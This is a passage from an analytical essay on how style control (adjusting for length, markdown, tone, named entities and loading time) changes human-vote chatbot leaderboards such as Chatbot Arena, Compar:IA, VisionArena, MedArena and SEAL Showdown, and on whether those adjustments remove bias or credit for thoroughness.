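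Ties also obscure what happened to Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest open model at the time. LMSYS lists it among the models that "rise substantially", but it ranks 6th overall both before and after the adjustment, with five models clearly ahead of it each time. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, which had tied with it for 6th, dropped to 11th and 18th. Llama's score may well have risen, but LMSYS's tables give only ranks, and its largest gain in rank was one place, on hard prompts.

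Ties alone don't explain the larger rank changes. Under style control, the number of models clearly ahead of Grok-2-mini rose from five to seventeen and the number clearly ahead of Claude 3 Opus fell from fifteen to nine, so the order of these models changed, whatever the reason.

### Which features moved the models

LMSYS also fitted the regression with length alone and with the three markdown features alone. For some models the choice mattered a good deal.

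| Model, all prompts | Raw | Length only | Markdown only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

With the same votes, Claude 3 Opus and the May 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro change places depending on which features are in the regression. Adjusting for length alone leaves Gemini six places ahead. Adjusting for markdown alone puts Claude 3 Opus five places ahead, and adjusting for all four features ties them for 10th. Claude 3 Opus probably used few headings and lists for the length of its answers, so it gained most when the regression adjusted only for markdown.

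The deduction for formatting depends on whether the regression also includes length. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold type add up to 0.211 without length and 0.074 with it. For an answer one standard deviation more formatted on all three measures, the deduction falls from about 37 rating points to 13. The length coefficient barely changes when formatting is added, so the regression attributes to length nearly all of the effect that the features share.

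The way the regression divides the effect between length and formatting is partly arbitrary, because it depends on which features LMSYS counted and how. A token count measures length exactly, but a count of list elements is a crude measure of structure, since it can't distinguish a well-ordered procedure from a disorganized set of bullet points. When two variables stand in for the same thing, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that measures it more precisely. If that thing were thoroughness, the token count might be the better proxy. A better measure of structure could account for some of the effect now attributed to length, so the results don't show that voters care about length and hardly notice lists.

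The choice of which features to adjust for hardly matters for a model whose responses are long and heavily formatted, because its score drops either way. Grok-2-mini falls to 15th under either partial adjustment and to 18th under the full one. The choice matters more for Claude 3 Opus, which rises two places when LMSYS adjusts for length alone and six when it adjusts for everything. The extra four places come from features that LMSYS itself describes as second-order. Models in the middle of the ranking must have had close scores for such a small deduction to have this effect.

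### Were small models exposed or thorough models marked down?

An easy interpretation of the reshuffle is that developers had tuned small models to present their answers attractively, voters rewarded the presentation, and style control returned the models to the ranks their content deserved. The rankings offer some support for this. In the raw ranking, GPT-4o-mini was 6th and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a newer and larger model from the same company, was 7th. In the adjusted ranking, the larger model is 6th and the small one is 11th. Grok-2 and Grok-2-mini were four places apart before the adjustment and thirteen apart after it.

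But size doesn't explain all of the drops. An April 2024 preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wasn't a small model, fell from 11th to 18th, further than GPT-4o-mini did. Grok-2 itself fell from 2nd to 5th. The models that fell presumably have a similar style, since style is the only thing the regression added.

The models that fell may instead have been explaining more. A developer that can't afford a large model might reasonably train a small one to show its steps, define its terms and answer likely follow-up questions. Users could find those answers more helpful than a terse reply from a stronger model, and vote for them. Style control would then have lowered the small model's score because of explanations that made it useful.

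The hard-prompt ranks seem to favour the second reading, but only slightly. If small models were winning on presentation alone, one might expect their raw ranks to be worse on hard prompts. Instead, GPT-4o-mini was 4th on hard prompts and 6th overall, and Grok-2-mini was 5th and 6th. However, the hard-prompt category has fewer votes, so its confidence intervals are wider and fewer models are clearly ahead of any given one. A model's rank can therefore improve on hard prompts without its answers being any better. Presentation may also sway voters more on hard prompts, where mistakes are difficult to spot.

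Nor can the size or direction of a model's move settle the matter. Since both fits reproduce each model's actual number of wins, the difference between a model's two strengths is roughly

$$\beta_{\text{raw}}-\beta_{\text{adjusted}}\approx\gamma_1\bar z_1+\gamma_2\bar z_2+\gamma_3\bar z_3+\gamma_4\bar z_4$$

where $\bar z_1$ to $\bar z_4$ are the model's average style differences from its opponents. Like the invented thorough and padded models, Grok-2-mini would have had the same deduction whatever it used its extra tokens for. A rank change shows how a model writes and how close its neighbours were.

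This is also why the match with people's experience of Claude is weak evidence for the adjustment. If Claude's answers were plainer and somewhat shorter than its rivals', Claude would rise just as far under style control whether the rivals were padding their answers or being thorough. In both cases, people who already thought Claude was underrated would have found the new ranking convincing.

The match also depends on which features LMSYS chose to control for. If it had controlled only for length, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained one place and Claude 3 Opus two, and the adjusted ranking would have seemed to vindicate Claude much less. There is no sign that LMSYS chose its features to get this result, and it published all three versions. But researchers who set out to explain why Claude ranks so low are more likely to stop adjusting the analysis once Claude ranks higher.

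A programmer who runs a chatbot's code learns whether it works, but an Arena voter may never run it. If most of the people who found Claude better were judging answers they had used, their opinion would be a useful check on the votes. But LMSYS doesn't identify them, and people who use Claude for programming may want shorter answers than the average Arena visitor does. In that case their preference would be real, but it wouldn't be a better guide to quality for everyone else. Overall, the sibling comparisons make the exposure explanation plausible for GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, but they rely on an outside belief that larger models are better.

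### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues at Arena, added emoji count and tone to the four existing style features. The researchers counted the emojis in each model's answers and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the tone of the answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject itself was.

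| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, close to its 2024 value even though many of the models were new. Emojis made almost no difference. A warm tone helped a little, and a neutral or mildly negative tone hurt. The coefficients for tone shrank when length and formatting were added to the regression, as the coefficient for lists had when length was added, so warm answers were probably also longer or more formatted.

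The uncorrected win rates suggest a larger effect of tone, but they also reflect differences between models. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of their battles and negative ones in 78%. If newer and stronger models also give more cheerful answers, their strength explains part of the 64%.

Under the extended adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, whose style was more subdued, rose noticeably. Chen and colleagues warn, as LMSYS did in 2024, that their analysis is observational. A positive tone may accompany better answers for reasons the regression doesn't account for.

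A chatbot that refuses a request or fails at it will often sound flat or apologetic, so adjusting for tone would give some points back to models that help less often. In other cases, the tone is part of what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat negative ones in 65% of battles and neutral ones in 54%, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the users in these battles typed something like "Roast me". Only an insulting answer follows that instruction, so adjusting for tone would deduct credit for doing the task.

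The Maverick result supports the exposure reading better than anything in the 2024 tables, because there is independent evidence of what Meta was trying to do. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that the experimental Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Developers also had ample opportunity to tune models this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some tested models privately on Arena without disclosing it and reported scores selectively, and argues that unequal access to Arena's data allowed some developers to overfit to the leaderboard.

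A developer who optimises for votes will adopt whatever wins them. That will include charm and length, but it could also include clearer explanations or fewer missed requirements. The fall of the experimental Maverick shows that part of its raw score was associated with length, formatting and tone, but not how much of that part was worthless to users.

Chen and colleagues planned to extend sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. Arena's changelog, which began in July 2025, has no entry for sentiment control as of late October 2026. Arena may have added it before then, but more probably it never became part of the standard adjustment.

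### The ranking in 2026

Arena now shows the adjusted ranking by default, so most readers see only scores already adjusted for style. On 18 November, Arena (2026) listed 422 models on its text leaderboard, with one score for each. The overview page doesn't label the scores as style-controlled, but they closely match the style-controlled scores that LLM Reference recorded in October. For instance, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526 points in November and 1,527.5 on the adjusted leaderboard of 28 October.

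Side-by-side ranks are easier to find for older models. A copy of the early 2025 leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has columns for both rankings. A preview of Grok-3 is 1st in the raw ranking and 3rd in the adjusted one. For the 2026 models, Arena's public dataset of its entire leaderboard history includes the text leaderboard with and without style control, but it hasn't always kept up with Arena's site. In a discussion on the dataset's page, *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a Gemini Flash model in the site's top ten was missing from the data, and a maintainer then updated it by hand. The two versions should be compared only when they have the same publication date, because otherwise new votes could look like an effect of style.

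The overview page gives enough information to calculate how much the rankings could depend on the adjustment. In the April 2025 regression, one standard deviation of length corresponded to about 41 rating points ($0.238\times173.7$). If that value is still similar, the last column below shows how much longer a model's responses would have to be, on average, than Gemini 4 Carbon's for the two to tie in the raw ranking.

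| Model | Position, 18 November 2026 | Score | Points behind the leader | Extra length needed to tie in the raw ranking (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 1,526 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | 1,521 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 3 | 1,518 | 8 | 0.19 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 4 | 1,511 | 15 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 1,507 | 19 | 0.46 |
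| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 6 | 1,504 | 22 | 0.53 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 10 | 1,498 | 28 | 0.68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 19 points behind Carbon in the adjusted ranking. If its answers were on average half a standard deviation longer than Carbon's, it would be slightly ahead in the raw ranking, and the length deduction alone would explain why it is behind after adjustment. If the two models write at similar length, Carbon would lead in both rankings. We can't tell from the table which is the case, and the current length coefficient may be larger or smaller than it was in 2025. But the top ten models are all within 28 points of each other, which is less than the deduction for one standard deviation of length, so their order could depend heavily on how much of the length coefficient is bias.

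Position numbers also mean something different now. The overview page numbers the models one by one in order of score, even when they have the same score, so Gemini 3.8 Flash and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 are 11th and 12th with 1,497 points each. In LLM Reference's record of the leaderboard of 22 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder were 2nd and 3rd with 1,508.7 points each, and each score had a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points. A move from 3rd to 2nd on this list may mean nothing at all, whereas the 2024 ranks would have shown the two models as tied. (The intervals have changed too. In July 2025 Arena began to give less weight to battles between models that meet often, and warned that this would widen the intervals and produce more ties.)

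The 2024 models are still on the list, in roughly the order they had under style control at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 234th, two versions of Llama-3.1-405B are 247th and 250th, Claude 3 Opus is 263rd, GPT-4o-mini is 272nd and Grok-2-mini is 282nd. In the raw ranking of August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini were both ahead of Claude 3 Opus, and Grok-2-mini was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

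Two more years of voting don't provide a separate test of the 2024 adjustment. Arena collects no new votes for retired models, so these positions probably rest mostly on old battles, and Arena still corrects them for length and formatting. Applying the same method to mostly the same votes should produce a similar order. The list does show that the reshuffle wasn't a quirk of one month's data or of the set of models Arena was serving in August 2024.

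### The randomised trials that LMSYS promised

A randomised trial of the kind LMSYS was looking forward to in 2024 would assign length and formatting to answers at random, so length would no longer be correlated with the other things that make an answer good.

Arena doesn't appear to have reported the trial it promised. Its site still carries the analysis, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, with the promise unchanged and no result added. Eight months after the promise, Chen and colleagues still called their analysis observational and listed further dimensions of style as future work, without mentioning a trial. The changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 doesn't mention one either. Arena may still have run one, because the changelog records changes to the leaderboard, and a trial that changed nothing might not appear in it.

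Arena could test the effect of formatting by showing some voters an answer with its headings and bold type and others the same words in plain text. The effect of length is harder to test because someone has to decide what to add or cut, as with the two Git answers.

Arena's mid-chat battles began as an experiment in March 2026, when it started turning 10% of visitors' ordinary one-model conversations into battles between two randomly chosen models. The experiment randomised which models answered, but not the length or formatting of their answers, which Arena has never set in its battles.

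## What votes in other arenas show about length, structure and completeness

Chatbot Arena's published style coefficients are averages over every kind of prompt. Other arenas have published more detailed results, which show when voters reward length and formatting most and give some clues about why.

The most detailed results come from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena that the French Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its votes, all from French-language conversations in which the voter picked a winner.

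Compar:IA's voters need no account and are not paid. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that schools and universities use the site widely, and that about 32% of prompts concern science and education. They also suspect that visitors to arenas often type short questions to test the models rather than to get something done. People who don't need an answer have less reason to care whether it is complete. Termignon and colleagues also list factual completeness among the qualities that a side-by-side comparison may miss. The votes could therefore understate how much thoroughness matters to someone with a real task.

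### What Compar:IA's voters reward

Voters on Compar:IA can chat with both models for several turns before choosing, and in 11% of the battles they kept chatting after they voted. In those battles, a word count of the whole conversation would include text the voter hadn't seen when choosing, so Zilinskas and colleagues rebuilt each answer as it stood at the moment of the vote. They also left out the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer.

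The study counts five kinds of formatting (bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji) and measures readability, sentence length, variety of vocabulary and total length in tokens. A simple measure of variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. The study therefore also uses a moving average of the ratio over a sliding window of 50 tokens, which has almost no relation to length in these data.

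The study used these features in the same kind of regression as style control, with a strength for each of the 116 models with at least 100 battles. The table shows how an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent. An asterisk marks estimates that can't be distinguished from zero.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With all formatting features | With formatting, length and language |
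|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety (moving average) | – | – | +16.8% |

Between two equal models, 19% higher odds mean about 54 wins in 100 instead of 50. The last column shows the joint model, which covers only the 127,092 battles with every measurement. In those same battles, the coefficient for bold is +20.4% with formatting alone, so the smaller sample doesn't explain why it falls in the joint model.

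Bold has a larger coefficient than length in the joint model, whereas length dominated in Chatbot Arena's regression, but the two results differ less than the coefficients suggest. LMSYS uses the proportional difference in length and Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference, so a standard deviation means something different in each. The joint model also includes the simple type-token ratio, which is associated with 26.3% lower odds of winning. That ratio falls as answers get longer, so some of the reward for length shows up as a penalty for a high ratio. Length had the largest coefficient before the language measures were added, so the joint model's +8.3% for length understates how strongly votes are associated with it.

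Vocabulary variety is probably the feature most closely tied to content. In the Git example, the warning about shared commits adds words that the rest of the answer doesn't need, while restating the question mostly repeats words already there. The measure is crude, though, because it detects repetition only within 50 tokens, so it would miss a closing summary of points made several paragraphs earlier. Technical terms also raise it whether or not the reader needs them. The estimate stayed between +11.7% and +13.3% when Zilinskas and colleagues left out function words, left out capitalised words (to exclude most names) or used a different measure of variety. If vocabulary variety does partly reflect content, then any ranking adjusted for it, including the study's fully adjusted one, takes away credit for content.

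### When extra length wins votes

The median answer in the study is 691 tokens long. One standard deviation of extra length is associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Vocabulary variety shows the opposite pattern, at +4.5% for shorter answers and +16.5% for longer ones.

We would expect roughly this if voters reward length because it lets an answer cover more. On the Git question, a few hundred extra tokens are enough to cover the remaining cases, and anything beyond that is padding. Among answers that are already long, voters would then care less about length and more about whether the extra text adds anything new.

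But a bias could produce the same numbers. A voter who has read neither answer can see that three paragraphs are longer than one sentence, but can't easily compare two answers that both run off the screen. Measuring length in tokens also contributes, because 300 extra tokens double a 300-token answer but add only a fifth to a 1,500-token one. Comparing simple questions with complicated ones could help separate these explanations. The reward for length should run out sooner on simple questions if voters want coverage, but at about the same length on both if they go by appearance.

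Either way, a single length coefficient fits badly. A model that writes 1,500 tokens where its rivals write 1,200 would lose points at a rate based partly on how much short answers gain from extra length. Chatbot Arena's proportional length measure reduces this problem.

### Code blocks, bold type and longer conversations

Zilinskas and colleagues also sorted the prompts by task. The table shows six of the nine tasks they report, with an asterisk where the 95% interval excludes zero.

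| Task | Battles | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |

Code blocks have almost no effect on votes on average, but they help in coding and hurt in writing. A code block preserves a program's indentation and shows the reader what to copy. In a translation it may mark off the translated text, but in an essay it looks odd. This pattern suggests that voters reward structure when it is useful, since voters who were merely impressed by formatting would presumably like it everywhere.

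Bold looks more like a general taste, since it is positive in eight of the nine tasks. However, bold type can help a reader find the main point in almost any long text, and the exception is translation, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. (These results are tentative. The study sorted prompts with keyword rules that nobody has validated, and about a third of the prompts ended up in "other". With this many estimates, a few will also be wrong by chance.)

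The joint model's estimate for bold changes more with the number of turns before the vote than its estimate for length does. About 89% of the votes came after a single turn. The table gives the estimates for these votes and for the rest.

| Feature | One turn | Two or more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headers | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% |

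The declines for bold and headers are statistically significant, but those for length and variety are not. One possible explanation is that bold mainly improves the first impression. After several turns, a voter has seen how each model responds to corrections and follows instructions, and has less need to judge by appearance. If so, much of the reward for bold in single-turn battles is superficial, while length reflects something voters still value once they know the models better.

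The same pattern could arise if bold text really helps readers. The first answer in a conversation is often an overview that readers need help navigating, and answers to follow-up questions tend to be narrower. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had studied. They add that people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of battles may differ in many other ways.

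The study's counting method may also contribute. It adds up formatting over all the turns before the vote, so the gap between two models can grow large in a long conversation. If the tenth bold phrase matters less to voters than the first, the estimated effect will shrink even if voters behave as before. Vocabulary variety would be less affected because it is averaged rather than summed.

### How far the models move

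The adjustment for formatting, length and language moves 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. Models that use heavy formatting drop in rank, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b drops the most, by 48 places. More concise models rise, including GPT-5.3, which gains 43 places.

Compar:IA's website adjusts for length and formatting by default, but visitors can switch the adjustment off. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded these ranks on 27 July 2026. The site and the study use different data, so their ranks aren't directly comparable.

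| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The adjusted ranking will look more sensible to anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to beat Mistral Medium, but that expectation comes from outside the votes, as it did with Claude's rise on Chatbot Arena in 2024. The adjusted ranking also goes against such expectations elsewhere in the list, since it puts the lighter Flash Lite 23 places above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

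In the study, adjusting only for formatting moves GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th, less than half of its full rise. The rest depends on how the regression treats length and language. Whether that part is justified depends on whether the model's short answers covered what users needed, and someone would have to read them to find out.

These shifts are large partly because many models have similar ratings. The raw and fully adjusted ratings still have a correlation of 0.93. When Zilinskas and colleagues add length and language to the formatting regression, the share of votes it classifies correctly rises only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Adjusting for formatting reverses which of the two models is rated higher in just 5.3% of battles. Presentation can therefore move a model by dozens of places without swaying many votes.

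### Three checks that don't settle the matter

Zilinskas and colleagues checked in three ways whether formatting is a bias or a sign of quality. They found that models that use more bold, lists and headers tend to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Better models may organise their answers better, but if voters are biased towards formatting, that would also raise these models' ratings, because the ratings are based on those votes.

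The correlation is still 0.46 after the adjustment, which suggests that these models also win votes for other reasons. These may be quality or aspects of style that the regression leaves out, such as tone.

Even if these features are part of quality, the correlation doesn't show that the adjustment removes any of it. The regression estimates a separate strength for each model, which includes any quality that goes with the model's usual style. Without those strengths, the estimate for bold would be +29.1% instead of +11.0%, and the adjustment deducts only at the lower rate. Overadjustment depends on whether a model's more formatted answers are also better than its own plainer ones, which a correlation between models can't show.

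As another check, they divided the models into three tiers by raw rating. Bold goes with 20.3% higher odds in the bottom tier, 12.2% in the middle and 13.5% at the top. Perhaps voters rely more on appearance when the content is poor, or perhaps weak models use bold mainly when they have something worth organising. The other features don't follow the same pattern. The estimate for headers is largest in the top tier (+13.7%) and close to zero in the middle, while the estimate for lists falls from +13.8% at the bottom to −5.4% at the top. The tiers also depend on the votes, so formatting helped decide which tier each model is in.

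The more a model formats, the more its rating falls under the adjustment, with a correlation of −0.98. This only confirms that the regression works as designed, since the deduction would be the same size whether it removed bias or quality.

### Captions, homework and named entities

In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) applied style control to 30,000 Chatbot Arena battles in which the user had uploaded an image. The votes date from 2024 and developers have since replaced the models, but the comparison between tasks is still useful. The table shows two of the style coefficients. Chou and colleagues used a separate program to count named entities (names of people, places, organisations and the like).

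| Task | Length | Named entities |
|---|---|---|
| All battles | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Captioning | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Humour | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Reading text in an image | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Diagrams | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Homework | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Entity recognition | 0.17 | 0.25 |

One standard deviation of length is worth about 80 rating points in captioning, where the user asks only for a description of the image, and 33 points in homework. Adjusting with the overall coefficient would deduct 47 points in both. A model that writes at length only on homework questions would therefore lose 14 points more than it gained from length, while one that does so only on captions would keep 33 points of its gain.

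Chou and colleagues suspect that most models can describe a picture adequately, so voters choose by style. Voters called both answers bad in 11% of captioning battles, compared with 31% of homework battles, which supports this explanation. If they are right, length affects votes most when the answers differ little in other ways.

Extra words usually add little once a homework problem has been answered, but a description of a photograph can nearly always include more detail, and a user may reasonably prefer the one that does. Captioning is the task in which length comes closest to thoroughness, and also the one that leaves the most room for style to decide the vote. We would therefore expect a large length coefficient whether voters were rewarding thoroughness or style.

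The models that dropped after style control give the bias explanation some support. InternVL2 and Reka Flash, which dropped in most categories, wrote unusually long answers for models of their class. Before the adjustment, InternVL2 ranked 7th for captioning but 11th for homework, so its style seems to have helped less on questions with right answers. Chou and colleagues suggest that some developers train their models to write long or attractively formatted answers, but add that this is "not necessarily bad".

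Careless voting probably isn't the main cause. When doctoral students rejudged 100 of the battles, they agreed with the original voters 72% of the time, excluding ties, and with one another 77% of the time. But the students may share the voters' preference for longer answers.

The control for named entities is harder to justify than the control for length. Chou and colleagues call the number of named entities "specificity" and treat it as a feature of style. Its coefficient is largest for entity recognition, where users ask the model to identify an object, place or person. If one model says a photograph shows a cathedral and another says it shows Chartres Cathedral, the name is the answer, and deducting points for it penalises the second model for doing what the user asked.

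The control is still defensible because the program counts names without checking them. A model that confidently names the wrong cathedral gets the same count as one that names the right one. If voters can't tell the difference, the coefficient partly reflects how much they reward confident errors. A count of correct names would measure substance, and analysts would presumably not want to subtract it.

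### Clinicians' votes

Voters who know the subject should be harder to impress with padding. MedArena accepts votes only from clinicians, who submit their own medical questions and take a median of 55 seconds to judge a pair of answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,571 of these clinicians' preferences between 12 models in *MedArena*. They measured each difference in style as a share of the two answers' combined total, as Chatbot Arena does.

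| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

The answers the clinicians preferred tended to be longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. But the length coefficient in the regression isn't statistically significant, and Wu and colleagues conclude that length doesn't meaningfully contribute to how clinicians perceive quality.

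Clinicians may care less about length than other voters, but the study is too small to show this. Its interval extends to 0.322 and so includes Chatbot Arena's estimate of 0.249, which means clinicians may care just as much.

The coefficient for bold type is very large, worth about 110 rating points, and the coefficient for lists is negative. It would be surprising if doctors liked bold type and disliked lists this much. Chatbots often begin each list item with a bold phrase, so the two counts tend to rise together, and a regression on a small sample can easily give too much weight to one and too little to the other. The counting rule may also count some bold phrases as list items, because it looks for an asterisk followed by a space, which can also occur at the end of a bold phrase in markdown.

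MedArena also asks voters why they chose an answer, which gives more direct evidence about the role of thoroughness in their votes, but only 153 preferences came with a reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, more than any other category, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons for clinical documentation, where an omission can matter, while clarity and presentation made up 60% of the reasons for communication with patients.

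These reasons suggest that clinicians value thoroughness, and that for some tasks presentation is part of what they want. The reasons don't rule out bias, since a clinician swayed by length alone might also call the longer answer "more detailed". Wu and colleagues argue that the detail must be more than extra text, because length has so little effect in the regression. If they are right, length is a poor proxy for thoroughness in these answers, and adjusting for it would remove little of the credit given for thoroughness. Consistent with this, the raw and adjusted ratings have a correlation of 0.96, although the top model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, falls to third after adjustment.

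### Everyday conversations and waiting time

Scale AI collects votes for its SEAL Showdown by interrupting ordinary conversations and asking users to compare two replies. Most of these users presumably want an answer to their question, unlike visitors who come to test the models, and 89% of the users who vote have a college degree. Longer answers still won more often. When two answers differed by 2,000 tokens, the longer one won 67% of the time and the shorter one won 20%, with the rest probably ties. These rates are uncorrected, so they also reflect differences in strength between wordy and terse models.

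Scale AI's technical report gives the direction of the style effects but not their coefficients. Users favour longer answers, more markdown and, unexpectedly, longer loading times. Google's Gemini models write the longest answers and lose the most when Scale AI adjusts for length. In September 2025 the full adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th among 13 models. By November the comparison included 22 models, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro 1st without style control and 12th with it. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 4th to 1st.

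The case for adjusting is stronger when a difference in formatting comes from how an arena serves a model. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini don't consistently use markdown when called through the API. It showed users the raw text, and both models tended to rank low. Adjusting for markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. A developer could probably fix much of the formatting with one line of instructions, so it seems reasonable not to penalize the model for it. But users in those battles did have to read the unformatted text, and the unadjusted ranking accurately reflects their experience.

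Controlling for loading time carries a clearer risk of overadjustment. Termignon and colleagues worried that voters on Compar:IA might favour faster answers, but Scale AI's users favour slower ones. Users probably don't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that they take a delay as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but also warns that an unmeasured factor may explain the result.

Models that reason at length before answering are slower, but the reasoning may also improve their answers. If it does, adjusting for loading time removes some of that benefit. When Scale AI adjusts for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking falls from 2nd to 7th. Versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts, so at least some of the extra time probably improves the answers.

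## Whether adjusted rankings agree better with outside measures of quality

If the points that style control deducts are mostly bias, deducting them should bring a ranking closer to measures of model quality that don't depend on the same votes. If they are mostly credit for thoroughness, it should move the ranking further away. Adjusting helps only if bias makes up more than half of the length coefficient, and a perfect outside measure would show whether it does. No perfect measure exists, so the result of the comparison depends heavily on what the available measures leave out.

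Most of these comparisons use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ models without ties it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two lists.

### AlpacaEval against Chatbot Arena

People usually cite a result from Dubois and colleagues in favour of adjusting. For the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena was 0.94 with raw win rates and 0.98 with length-controlled ones. By the formula above, a model's typical (root-mean-square) displacement between the two lists fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95 for length-balanced win rates and 0.96 for length-normalised ones, which divide the raw win rate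 by a function of the average difference in length. The improvement from 0.94 to 0.98 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07 in a bootstrap test, which repeats a comparison on random resamples of the data).

The Arena ranking in this comparison was unadjusted. Dubois and colleagues used leaderboards from the spring of 2024, and LMSYS didn't introduce style control until the end of that August. Removing the reward for length from AlpacaEval therefore brought it closer to a ranking in which long answers still had their full advantage.

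This makes sense if length raised the LLM judge's scores much more than it raised people's. Suppose each standard deviation of length adds $g_J$ to a model's score from the judge and $g_H$ to its score from Arena's voters. For a model with average relative length $\bar L$, the raw AlpacaEval score differs from Arena's by $(g_J-g_H)\bar L$, and the length-controlled score differs by $g_H\bar L$ in the other direction. The second difference is smaller when $g_H$ is less than half of $g_J$. Other things being equal, the rise to 0.98 suggests that length affected the judge's scores more than twice as strongly as people's.

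The changes in rank fit this explanation. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, rose the most (the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places), and open models trained on preference data fell the most. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

But the result doesn't show whether the voters' own, smaller reward for length is a bias. Even if voters liked long answers only because those answers were thorough, a judge could still have rewarded length too much, and correcting it would have raised the correlation just the same. An adjustment designed purely to imitate Arena would remove only the judge's excess, $g_J-g_H$, and leave the voters' reward for length in place. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and suspect that its voters may pay attention to surface features at the expense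 of things that are harder to judge, such as factuality. Their result is a decent argument for correcting an LLM judge, but it has little bearing on whether Arena should adjust its own votes for length.

### Compar:IA against capability benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking, which is based on human votes, with seven capability benchmarks that involve no votes. Their main comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They also used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and five benchmarks of mathematics, coding and reasoning. They matched models only when the versions were identical, and left out any benchmark with fewer than ten matches.

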